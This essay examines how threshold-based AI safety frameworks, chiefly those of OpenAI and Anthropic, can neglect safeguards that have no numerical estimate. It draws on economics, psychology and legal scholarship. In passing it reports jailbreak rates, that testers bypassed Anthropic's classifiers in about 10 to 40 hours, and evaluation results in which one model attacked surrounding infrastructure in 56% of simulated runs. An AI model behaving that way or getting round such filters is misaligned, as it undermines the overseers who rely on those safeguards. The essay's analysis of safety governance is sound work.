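# Unquantified safety measures in AI decisions governed by thresholds

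## How threshold decisions work and which safety measures are hard to count

An unquantified safety measure is a precaution whose effect on risk has no accepted numerical estimate, because nobody has measured it or nobody can measure it in time. Prompt software patching is usually one, and so is a workplace where staff can report mistakes without fear of punishment. Nuclear regulators, spaceflight engineers and bank supervisors have all had to decide how much weight to give such measures. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem, because many of them use thresholds to decide whether to train or release a model. A threshold is a level that a developer or regulator sets in advance and that changes what the developer must do once a model reaches it. Above the threshold, the developer usually has to show that its safeguards work, and it can leave out a precaution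 that has no numerical estimate even when experts think the precaution is worthwhile. But a developer that is allowed to rely on judgement without numbers can also use that judgement as an excuse to go ahead.

Developers set out their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* presented the idea publicly in September 2023. It was published by METR, then called ARC Evals, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR proposed that a developer commit to naming the observations that would indicate further scaling is unsafe (limits), specifying the protective measures that dangerous capabilities require (protections), testing often enough to catch early warning signs (evaluation), pausing if capabilities outran protections (response),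 and letting outsiders check that it kept its commitments (accountability). METR gave the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory work. Before building such a model, a developer would need security strong enough to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Before deploying it, the developer would also need monitoring and restrictions on use.

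METR hoped the scheme would suit both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry, since development would halt only where tests found danger. It also expected the commitment to show developers which protective measures to prioritize, and listed information security first among the candidates. METR therefore meant the scheme to give more priority to measures that the scheme may now push aside. It warned that the science of dangerous-capability tests was very new and might not yield metrics that catch real warning signs without constant false alarms.

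Anthropic (2023) released its Responsible Scaling Policy a week before METR's post and has since rewritten it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges METR's proposal as one source of OpenAI's approach.

### What the thresholds refer to

Most frontier safety frameworks do not set a maximum acceptable probability of disaster. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) compared twelve developers' frameworks and found that such documents "typically do not use explicit quantitative risk thresholds", unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

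Thresholds can be set on computing power, capability or risk. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer can calculate that figure before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do. A capability threshold describes something a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places a model at the "High" level if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known biological or chemical threats. A risk threshold is a probability or an expected amount of harm. Under certification guidance for large airliners, a catastrophic failure should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per hour of flight. Aircraft designers have failure rates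 for parts, so they can estimate how much a duplicate hydraulic line lowers that probability. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the ways an AI model might contribute to a catastrophe.

Frontier safety frameworks rely mostly on capability thresholds, which developers usually define in words. A few developers use numbers. According to the comparison by Bengio and colleagues, xAI and the coding company Magic set thresholds as scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Late in 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

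Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it equals exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would score 10, and lower scores are better. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's scores, which come from its internal code. Like benchmark scores, perplexity scores measure performance and do not estimate harm.

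### One release, from threshold to sign-off

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how numbers enter a threshold decision. The threshold, then almost a year and a half old, comes from the *Preparedness Framework*. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Somebody has to decide what "many", "hardened" and "novel" mean for a given model.

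OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to write attacks on known vulnerabilities. Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, so OpenAI built a second set of 20 that had become known more recently. While working through that set, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox and went from an unprivileged user to full control of the operating system. None of these scores is equivalent to the threshold. OpenAI weighed the results together and concluded that Astra met it.

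That conclusion meant that safeguards were required, but the framework gives little guidance on which ones. Its examples of safeguards stop at the High level. At the Critical level, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI had already paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after an earlier security incident, and it held back larger runs until 28 August. That month the company was also rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September it announced that safeguards at this level must cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Judging by the published documents, OpenAI settled what the Critical standard had to cover only shortly before it declared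 the standard met.

The evidence that the safeguards were adequate was more numerical. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts that try to trick a model out of its refusals, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In simulated tests that tempted a model to attack surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task, Sol attempted the attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The framework has OpenAI identify an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but the announcement gives these scores without the thresholds. Astra complied with about one jailbreak in twelve, and whether that is tolerable depends on how well the other layers, such as automatic classifiers and account monitoring, catch what gets through. In a later addition to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed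 failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. The criterion is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards met this criterion but did not say who had made the decision. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each move from research to internal use and from internal use to release, with determinations that "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. OpenAI has also begun to work towards safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's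 *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats them as a distant ideal.

Astra's biology results show more clearly how developers use numbers to judge whether a model has reached a threshold defined in words. OpenAI could not directly test whether a novice would succeed in making a weapon, so it used four tests of laboratory knowledge and gave each an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have reached the High level.

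| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The indicative threshold for three of the tests is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The tacit-knowledge test uses a consensus of experts, and Astra passed it only because OpenAI counted refusals as successes, to avoid mistaking a refusal for inability. OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution, but noted that later laboratory studies might change that conclusion. It was less sure about the Critical level in biology, where it described setting an indicative threshold for three new tests as "difficult" and chose provisional values using internal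 discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. These numbers depend on a good deal of judgement, but they have an advantage over judgement alone because an outsider can see the score and the pass mark and dispute either.

### Why a measure resists counting

Refusal training produces a percentage that decision-makers can compare with last year's, but much security work produces no such figure. The *Preparedness Framework* suggests ways to assess each group of safeguards against misuse and against misbehaviour by the model, but its list of security controls includes no such suggestions. The list covers patching, access reviews, round-the-clock incident response and outside audits, without estimating what any of them contributes. The credited effect of a measure, meaning the reduction in risk that a decision rule recognises for it, can therefore be smaller or larger than the real reduction.

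One reason some safety measures are hard to quantify is that the harms they address are rare. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and there is no series of such events from which to calculate a rate. Even lesser disasters, such as the theft of model weights, are too infrequent. Anthropic's October 2024 plans for ASL-3, the deployment and security safeguards it activated in May 2025, included multi-party authorisation, which prevents any employee from accessing model weights alone. Suppose a developer adopts this rule and suffers no theft for three years. If every year carries the same independent probability of theft, that probability could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 300 years without a theft. Hired attackers can test whether the authorisation step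 stops them, but their success rate doesn't show how many real thieves will try.

Other measures do a little against many threats. Endpoint patching, also on Anthropic's list, keeps the software on employees' machines up to date, which closes openings that a foreign intelligence service, a criminal gang, a disgruntled employee or a misaligned model might use. OpenAI's procedure, however, starts from the separate ways a severe harm could occur and maps safeguards to each. Patching may look marginal against each of these and still reduce total risk more than a specialised filter that is the main safeguard against only one. Calculating patching's total benefit would require an estimate for every threat, including those nobody has thought of yet.

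The benefits of a safety measure may also arrive after the decision. Axios reported that OpenAI was devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act. Such research may make a model two generations away much safer without measurably improving the safety of the one awaiting release. OpenAI recognises this problem in its threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. It wants safety and security investments to be well advanced at the High level, because they must be in place by the time a model becomes Critical. Such work doesn't count if the release decision depends only on whether today's model is safe enough.

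The last cause is that some measures depend on how people behave. Anthropic has a policy that lets employees report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and protects them from retaliation. Its value depends on whether a worried engineer speaks up and whether a manager under deadline listens. Counting reports does not measure that value, because a rise from two a year to ten could mean that there were more breaches or that staff trust the channel more. A year with no reports could mean that staff complied or that they were afraid to report.

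Some of these causes make measurement harder than others, and it matters whether a safety measure's effect has merely not been measured or cannot be measured before the decision is due. The effect of patching is largely unmeasured, but a developer could hire attackers to work on two copies of a network, one fully patched and one a month behind, and compare how often they get in. A few weeks might be enough to get a numerical result, though it would hold only for those attackers and those networks. No experiment of that length can show how a reporting policy affects candour over five years, or how today's research will affect a model that does not yet exist. What can be measured in time also depends on the deadline, since a year-long study would be too late for a release next month but feasible for a decision about next year's security budget.

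If a developer could have measured a safeguard but did not, the sensible response is to ask for the measurement. Only if the measurement cannot arrive in time must the safeguard be judged on other grounds or required outright. OpenAI requires its security controls for High models whatever their individual effect, so a threshold rule need not exclude unquantified measures. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that nobody can evaluate a level of security from principles like these, and that the framework leaves very unclear how much assurance would suffice for the other safeguards. A compulsory list keeps measures such as patching in the decision, but it may also give a company credit for patching badly.

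### Two questions for the cases

It has not yet been shown that threshold rules cause neglect. A developer may drop a measure because it is expensive or because something else works better, rather than because it lacks a number. In 2025, for example, OpenAI "deprioritized" safety drills in favour of continuous red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers) and assessment of its safeguards. Countable work may have displaced uncountable work here, since red-teaming generates success rates while drills train people. But the change fits equally well with OpenAI's own explanation, that continuous testing is more durable than an occasional exercise. The cases therefore need to show whether decision-makers neglect measures they believe in because the rule requires a figure that those measures cannot supply.

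If they do, the other question is whether any arrangement prevents the neglect without letting weak arguments through. The usual candidate is a review channel, which lets a concern or a measure reach the decision-makers without first passing the numerical test. An engineer might use it to defend patching or a training programme, but an executive might also use it to argue that a strong safety culture makes up for a failed test, so the channel needs some way to distinguish the two kinds of argument.

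## Why counted evidence displaces the rest: a worked decision and 21 experiments

An invented example shows how a threshold rule can leave out a measure that everyone involved believes in. A developer estimates that releasing its new model carries a 4% risk of severe harm, and its rule permits release only if the risk is 1% or lower. Few real frameworks state such a percentage, but using one makes the logic easier to follow. The developer can take two precautions. Measure A is a filter on dangerous requests, which tests have shown cuts the risk by 80%. Measure B is faster software patching, which is cheap. The company's security experts think B would cut the remaining risk by 20% to 70%, but nobody has tested this, so the developer counts its effect as zero.

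With A alone, the risk is 4% × 0.20 = 0.8% and the model passes. B would lower the risk to about 0.44% if its real effect were 45%, the midpoint of the experts' range, but the developer does not need B to release the model. If A cuts the risk by only 70%, the risk is 1.2% and the model fails. Adding B may well bring the real risk under the limit, but the calculated risk stays at 1.2%, so the model fails.

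| | A cuts risk by 80% | A cuts risk by 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated risk, A alone | 0.80% (pass) | 1.20% (fail) |
| Calculated risk, A and B, no credit for B | 0.80% (pass) | 1.20% (fail) |
| Calculated risk, A and B, 20% credit for B | 0.64% (pass) | 0.96% (pass) |
| Real risk if B cuts the remainder by 45% | 0.44% | 0.66% |
| Real risk if B cuts the remainder by 10% | 0.72% | 1.08% |

The result does not depend on these two values for A. If B gets no credit, the model passes whenever A cuts the risk by at least 75%, regardless of B.

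The rule does the most damage when money is short. Suppose A cuts the risk by 70% and the developer can afford only one more project before the release date. Improving the filter to cut the risk by 75% would bring it to exactly 1%. Adopting B instead would bring the real risk to between 0.36% and 0.96%, by the experts' estimate. B is the better choice even by their most pessimistic estimate, but under the rule only the improved filter gets the model released.

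One remedy is to credit B with the lowest effect the experts consider plausible, which is 20%. The calculated risk then falls from 1.2% to 0.96%, and the model passes. But B has to cut the remaining risk by about 17% to bring it under the limit, so the decision depends on whether the experts' 20% is sound. If somebody eager to release the model has inflated the figure and the real effect is 10%, the developer releases a model with a risk of 1.08%. Crediting B also lets the developer relax A, which then needs to cut the risk by only about 69%. The developer could spend less on the testable filter and rely more on patching, which it cannot test.

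The example assumes that the developer stops adding safety measures once it has passed. A company that wanted to reduce risk wherever doing so took little money or effort would adopt B anyway, which the rule allows. The arithmetic therefore shows only that the rule gives the developer no reason to adopt B. Whether B is neglected depends on how people divide their time, money and attention.

### Rewarding the part of a job that can be measured

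Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. One of their examples was a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested, so they preferred a fixed salary. The standard economic theory of the time supported paying by test scores, because it treated work as a single quantity that better incentives would increase.

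In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, a worker divides effort between several tasks. The personal cost of effort rises more and more steeply as the worker does more. The employer receives the benefit of the work but sees only imperfect signals of the effort behind it. Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. The worker dislikes risk, so the employer has to pay extra if luck strongly affects the measurement. Suppose there are two tasks and the employer cannot measure the second at all. The best rate of pay for the first is then

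α = (v₁ − v₂ · c₁₂/c₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(c₁₁ − c₁₂²/c₂₂))

Here v₁ and v₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on each task. c₁₁ and c₂₂ measure how quickly the cost of extra effort on a task rises as the worker does more of it, and c₁₂ measures how strongly work on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other. r is the worker's aversion to risk, and σ² is the amount of noise in the measurement.

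If the tasks compete for the same hours, c₁₂ is positive and the best rate of pay falls. In an invented example, both tasks are equally valuable (v₁ = v₂ = 1), the measurement has no noise, and c₁₂ is half of c₂₂. The best rate is then 0.5, half what it would be if the tasks did not compete. If the unmeasured task were more than twice as valuable as the measured one, the best rate would be negative, and the employer would do better to penalise measured output. If work on one task instead makes the other easier, c₁₂ is negative and the best rate rises.

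Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is courteous or attentive to detail. The proof relies on three further assumptions:

- The builder's cost depends only on total hours, so an hour spent on one task is just as tiring as an hour spent on the other.
- The job is worthless to the homeowner if the builder gives the unmeasured part no attention at all.
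- The builder is willing to work a certain number of hours without any bonus.

Even a small bonus for punctuality then makes the builder spend every hour on punctuality. With a fixed fee, the builder does not mind how the hours are divided and follows the homeowner's wishes. The best bonus is therefore zero, even for a builder who is indifferent to risk.

Unlike a wage, a development team's reward, permission to release, arrives all at once when the team meets the standard. A team that has comfortably met it gains nothing from more measured work and can spend time on patching. A team that is just short, such as the one whose filter cuts the risk by 70%, has the strongest reason to neglect everything unmeasured. The assumption that tasks compete also fits some AI work better than other work. The researchers who train filters and the staff who patch laptops may be different people, in which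 case only their budgets compete. Anthropic's security priorities are one place to look for such competition. Some measured work also helps unmeasured work. For example, logs that let testers count successful attacks also help staff respond to incidents.

The theory does not imply that developers should abolish thresholds. A fixed fee works for the builder because the builder will do a decent job without a bonus. A developer under commercial pressure may not do a decent job without a risk limit, which is partly why such limits exist. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss two other ways to protect unmeasured work. An employer can restrict competing activities by rule, which they describe as common where performance is hard to assess. A compulsory list of security controls works similarly, because staff cannot drop controls to get a better test score. An employer can also divide the tasks between workers.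 In a simplified case with two workers, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that one should get the most easily measured tasks, with stronger incentives, and the other should get the rest. For an AI developer, that might mean a security team with its own budget and managers who gain nothing from an early release.

Holmstrom and Milgrom support their theory with Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein's study of why some electronics firms employed their own sales staff while others used independent representatives. The best predictor of an employed sales force was the difficulty of measuring each person's sales. That fits the theory, because independent representatives work on strong incentives, which are risky when measurement is poor. But a pattern in sales jobs is only indirect evidence about how an AI developer would treat patching.

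### What the experiments found

People may favour numbers even when nobody rewards them for doing so. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, ran 21 preregistered experiments, eight main ones with 9,303 participants and thirteen supplementary ones with 13,936. In twenty of the experiments, people shifted towards whichever option looked better on the attribute described by a number, an effect they call quantification fixation. The remaining experiment tested a rival explanation.

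The typical experiment offered two options, each better than the other in one respect. The researchers randomly varied which attribute appeared as a number and which appeared as words, icons or a bar graph, and tried to keep the information the same. In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between the Hotel Milton, which cost $100 a night and had three stars, and the Hotel Luxe, which cost $400 and had five. Half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. The other half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. Of those who saw the prices as numbers, 33.0% chose the Hotel Luxe, compared with 51.6% of those who saw the ratings as numbers. Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions, was 0.379. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

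In a second experiment, 2,000 people chose which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance in the company (95% against 80%) and the other was more likely to stay (90% against 70%). Some participants saw phrases such as "almost certain" in place of percentages, with a key that gave the percentage for each phrase. This time the researchers added groups that saw both attributes in the same format.

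| Attributes shown as numbers | Share choosing the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Both | 27.9% |
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Likelihood of advancement only | 44.2% |
| Likelihood of staying only | 21.8% |

The first two groups' choices did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so replacing all the words with numbers did not clearly change the choice. The distortion came from mixing words with numbers. A committee making a release decision faces the same mixture when it reads a refusal rate alongside a description of the company's safety culture.

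Participants might have assumed that an attribute was given as a number because it was important. The researchers tested this with a restaurant choice where the format had strongly affected people's preferences, asking a new group of 500 whether cost or travel time mattered more. Cost came first for 72.4% of those who saw cost as a number and 76.4% of those who saw travel time as a number, which is not a significant difference. The format therefore changed people's choices without changing what people said was important. Experts who neglect a precaution they consider worthwhile would show a similar gap between choices and stated priorities. But different people answered the two questions, so the results do not show that any individual chose against their own priorities.

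### Why numbers have an advantage

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to "comparison fluency", the ease with which people can use information to judge differences. The gap between 75 and 25 is easier to see than the gap between two descriptions. To test this explanation, they asked 2,000 people to choose between two plans for a park, one with greater benefit to the community and the other more efficient. Some participants saw the scores as 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same values as awkward fractions, 51/68 and 23/92.

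With the easy scores, 84.1% chose the more beneficial plan when benefit was given as a number, and 75.0% did when efficiency was, a gap of 9.1 points. With the awkward fractions, the figures were 72.7% and 78.4%, a gap of 5.7 points in the other direction. A further experiment with different scores also found that awkward numbers weakened the effect. Numbers therefore seem to influence choices at least partly because they are easy to compare.

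This suggests that a developer could protect unquantified measures by describing them in a form that is easier to compare, but rating words alone may not be enough. In another experiment, 1,000 people chose between two conference sites rated from 1 to 5 for transport connections and for sustainability. Although they could see throughout that "excellent" meant 5 and "moderate" meant 3, 78.0% chose the better-connected site when only the connections score was shown as a number, compared with 60.8% when only the sustainability score was. A committee might similarly give too little weight to an "excellent" rating for incident response if it appeared next to a precise test score.

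Most of the experiments asked people to choose between two options, whereas a release committee usually judges one model against a standard. The *Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"* describe an experiment closer to the committee's situation, in which each of 1,000 participants saw only one of the two hotels and decided whether to book it. Of those who saw the Hotel Luxe, 72.4% booked it when its rating was a number and 40.2% when its price was. A numerical price should have increased bookings for the Hotel Milton by drawing attention to how cheap it was, but 45.4% booked it when the price was a number and 49.6% when the rating was, which the researchers treat as no difference. The effect can therefore be large when people judge an option on its own, but it appeared for only one of the two hotels.

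### From online participants to expert committees

The participants were mostly online workers, with some visitors to university laboratories and other members of the public. Many received 32 cents for a two-minute survey about an imaginary choice. Members of a safety committee, by contrast, know their subject, discuss the evidence, can ask for more of it and may have to defend their decision. The experiments show that changing the format alone can shift a choice, but not how large the shift would be in such a committee.

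People favored the quantified measure even when their pay depended on the choice. In a hiring game, 1,000 participants chose a worker and received a bonus that depended on the worker's score in a trivia quiz. They saw how the candidates had scored in a mathematics game and in a game about judging angles, with only one of the two scores given as a number. When the mathematics score was the number, 66.5% of participants chose the candidate who had done better in mathematics, compared with 54.5% when the angles score was the number (h = 0.245). The mathematics score was the better predictor of quiz performance, so participants earned 6% less when the angles score was the number. A preference for numbers helped when the number was the better guide, so a committee that relies on a well-designed test may do better than one that gives a vague assurance equal weight.

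Being comfortable with numbers may not protect experts from this effect either. In one experiment, a representative sample of 602 American adults decided which of two charities should receive a dollar. One charity was chosen by 56.0% when its stronger attribute was given as a number and by 25.9% when its weaker attribute was. The gap was wider among people who said they were comfortable with numbers, while scores on a short test of numerical ability made no significant difference. AI researchers are probably more comfortable with numbers than most people, so there is some reason to expect the effect among them. But the experiment did not measure knowledge of the subject, and an experienced security engineer may know what the numbers leave out.

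Participants in the experiments also knew more about the attribute without a number than people making real safety decisions do. The researchers tried to give participants the same information in either format, so that any change in their choices was a distortion. A committee considering measure B has only a guess of 20% to 70% to compare with a tested 80%, and can reasonably give the guess less weight. If the committee ignores patching altogether, we can't tell from the experiments how much of that is bias and how much is justified caution.

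### What a partial calculation leaves out

Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, described the same tendency in the courts. He thought it affected both the people who build a calculation and those who read its result, and he summed up the attitude as "If you can't count it, it doesn't exist." Tribe, a Harvard law professor, was answering a proposal by the lawyer Michael Finkelstein and the statistician William Fairley. They wanted expert witnesses to help jurors combine statistical evidence with the rest of a case using Bayes' theorem, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

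Finkelstein and Fairley imagined a woman killed with a knife after a violent quarrel with her boyfriend. A palm print on the knife resembles his, and such prints occur in one case in a thousand. Suppose a juror thought before hearing about the print that there was a 25% chance that the boyfriend had used the knife to kill her. On Finkelstein and Fairley's assumptions, the probability rises to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.001) ≈ 0.997.

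This calculation assumes that the boyfriend would certainly have left a matching print if he had done it, and that otherwise only a coincidence could explain the match. But a killer might wear gloves or wipe the handle, and somebody else might have planted the boyfriend's knife to frame him. Tribe supposed a 10% chance that a guilty boyfriend would leave no matching print and a 10% chance of a frame-up. The probability then becomes

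(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.101) ≈ 0.75.

Tribe had no evidence for either 10%, and he did not expect a jury to have any. An expert can say how rare a print is but usually cannot say how likely a frame-up is. The jury would therefore receive a precise 0.997 and have to adjust it for possibilities that nobody could quantify. Tribe concluded that counting only some of the important factors might well produce more mistakes than counting none.

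This concern had already come up in a real trial, *People v. Collins*. A California prosecutor multiplied six assumed probabilities to argue that there was only one chance in twelve million that a randomly chosen couple would match the witnesses' descriptions. The jury convicted. The state's supreme court overturned the verdict in 1968, partly because nobody had supplied evidence for the six probabilities and some of the characteristics overlapped. It also warned that jurors could not put a number on the chance that witnesses were mistaken or lying, and might therefore give the calculation too much weight. Nobody can know whether the jury would have convicted without the calculation.

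A release calculation overestimates risk if it omits a useful precaution such as B, and underestimates it if it omits a hazard. Suppose hazards that nobody has counted add 0.3 percentage points to the invented model's 0.8%. The real risk is then 1.1%, so the model passes when it should fail. Faster patching might reduce some of those hazards too, and if it cut the whole risk by 45%, about 0.6% would remain. An unquantified measure can therefore be most valuable when the estimate used to justify leaving it out is wrong.

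Tribe's evidence for the psychological part of his argument is weak. He inferred that Finkelstein and Fairley had overlooked the possibility of a frame-up because it was awkward to handle, but they may have left it out to simplify an example, which is the reason they gave for assuming that a guilty man would leave a print. Tribe also thought a professional body with enough skill and time might overcome the tendency, and he objected to the formal use of these methods at trial, not to mathematical analysis in general. A safety committee is more like that professional body than like a jury. It could also try several values for each missing factor, as Tribe did, to see whether the decision changes. If almost any plausible value of B would change the decision, the committee has a good reason to get B measured first.

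### Legible problems and the timing of release

Wei Dai (2025) claims in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that progress on the safety problems leaders understand can make a catastrophe more likely. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment while it appears unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may allow deployment before anyone has solved it. Dai argues that solving the legible problems first brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. He concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for preventing an existential catastrophe, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

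Legibility is different from quantification, since executives can understand why patching matters without an estimate of its effect and may not understand a precise measurement. But a successful test can satisfy leaders in the way Dai describes. In the invented example, improving A's effect from 70% to 80% turns a fail into a pass. Suppose the model also has a problem that nobody in charge has recognised, which adds 2 percentage points of risk. With the better filter, the developer releases a model with a total risk of about 2.8%. With the weaker filter, it would have held the model back, and its researchers would have had more time to find the problem.

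When readers asked for examples of legible problems, Dai gave some, including models that help terrorists build biological weapons. He left examples of illegible ones out of the original post because he expected most readers to misunderstand them or dismiss them as unreal. He later published a separate list. His caution is understandable, but it points to a difficulty with the argument, which is that an outsider cannot easily tell an important problem that leaders fail to understand from an unimportant one that they have good reason to ignore.

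Several readers doubted that leaders would hold back a system because of a problem they understood. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies to deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. If these readers are right, solving a legible problem makes a system safer without speeding up its release, and Dai's objection to such work fails.

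Dai replied that the argument still applies to whichever problems are "actually likely to gate deployment". This version is easier to defend, but it requires finding out which problems those are. OpenAI's pause in training Astra offers some evidence, since a visible problem delayed the work until better safeguards allowed it to continue. But this was one company's response to a problem that had already caused an incident, and other developers might have carried on.

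There is also a case for working on legible problems even when they do hold up deployment. Dai credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with the argument that solving problems in current models can build the knowledge needed for less obvious problems later. A reader added that trying to solve a partly legible problem may help others understand it. Dai's argument is therefore strongest where a fix teaches researchers little about the remaining dangers and removes the last obstacle to release. A developer in that position would need to finish its unquantified safety work before the final test, or make that work a condition of release, because the rule gives the developer no reason to wait once the model passes.

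## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) made some of the company's safety work a condition of training and releasing new models. The policy set the safeguards required at each level of capability, and many readers took it to mean that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the policy affected the company's priorities. He published it on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic dropped the implied commitment to pause.

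Karnofsky led the revision that he defends in the post. He worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its policy, joined full-time in January 2025 and started pushing for the change a month later. He gives no budgets or staff numbers, so outsiders cannot check how effort was divided. He takes responsibility for having emphasised the protection of model weights, and now doubts that this was the best aspect of security to prioritise.

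He thinks the policy was most useful as a "forcing function", a public target that makes a company act more urgently than it otherwise would. He thinks this required only that people at the company would be embarrassed to miss a standard they had publicly linked to safety, not that the commitment be unbreakable.

### Resistance to jailbreaks

Karnofsky's main example of success, which he calls partial, is resistance to jailbreaks on a few weapons topics. The ASL-3 deployment standard required Anthropic to make it hard for novices to get its models' help in producing such weapons. Its researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, additional models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Karnofsky says they prioritized this work largely because of the policy, but concedes that they might have found a better use for their time.

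Besides developing the classifiers, Anthropic needed engineers to build them into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems fast and cheap, and adjust the systems whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff had to answer customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked and decide who deserved an exemption. The companies that offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. These tasks fell to teams with different managers and priorities, and their members did not all agree about what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, met many of them regularly and took part in decisions that might weaken the protection.

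A written report also helped. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it explained to its board and the public why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky says that when staff later considered changing a classifier or granting an exemption, somebody would often point out that they would have to explain why in the next update of the report. This worked without anyone needing to estimate the effect of the change.

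Much of this coordination was an unquantified safety measure, and the target encouraged it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the measured and unmeasured tasks were complements, because a classifier could not block many jailbreaks unless several departments cooperated. A threshold may therefore protect unmeasured work that contributes directly to passing the test.

People disagree about whether the protection is strong enough. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky that someone could jailbreak basically any model with roughly ten hours of effort, a trivial delay for anyone seriously trying to build a biological weapon. He said he had spent only about five hours on the question and might be wrong. Another commenter noted that Habryka's example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's ASL-3 protections did not cover at the time. A member of the team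 behind that example said the team had later bypassed the biological filters too, with about 40 hours of work, and had reported the flaw, and that the jailbreak no longer works. Forty hours is still a short time for a group prepared to spend months on a weapon, though repeated attempts give Anthropic more chances to detect them through monitoring.

Karnofsky is unsure whether the goal deserved so much energy. He asks whether moderate resistance on many topics might have been better than strong resistance on a few. His evidence is therefore stronger on whether the policy could change a company's behavior than on whether it changed Anthropic's behavior in the best way.

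### Model weights and "unsexy" security

The results for information security were more mixed. Karnofsky says the ASL-3 security standard led Anthropic to expand its security capacity, which he considers good. It also led to a focus on model weights and a handful of measures, above all egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and at most one megabyte can leave each second, a thief would need about eleven and a half days to copy them, which gives defenders time to notice.

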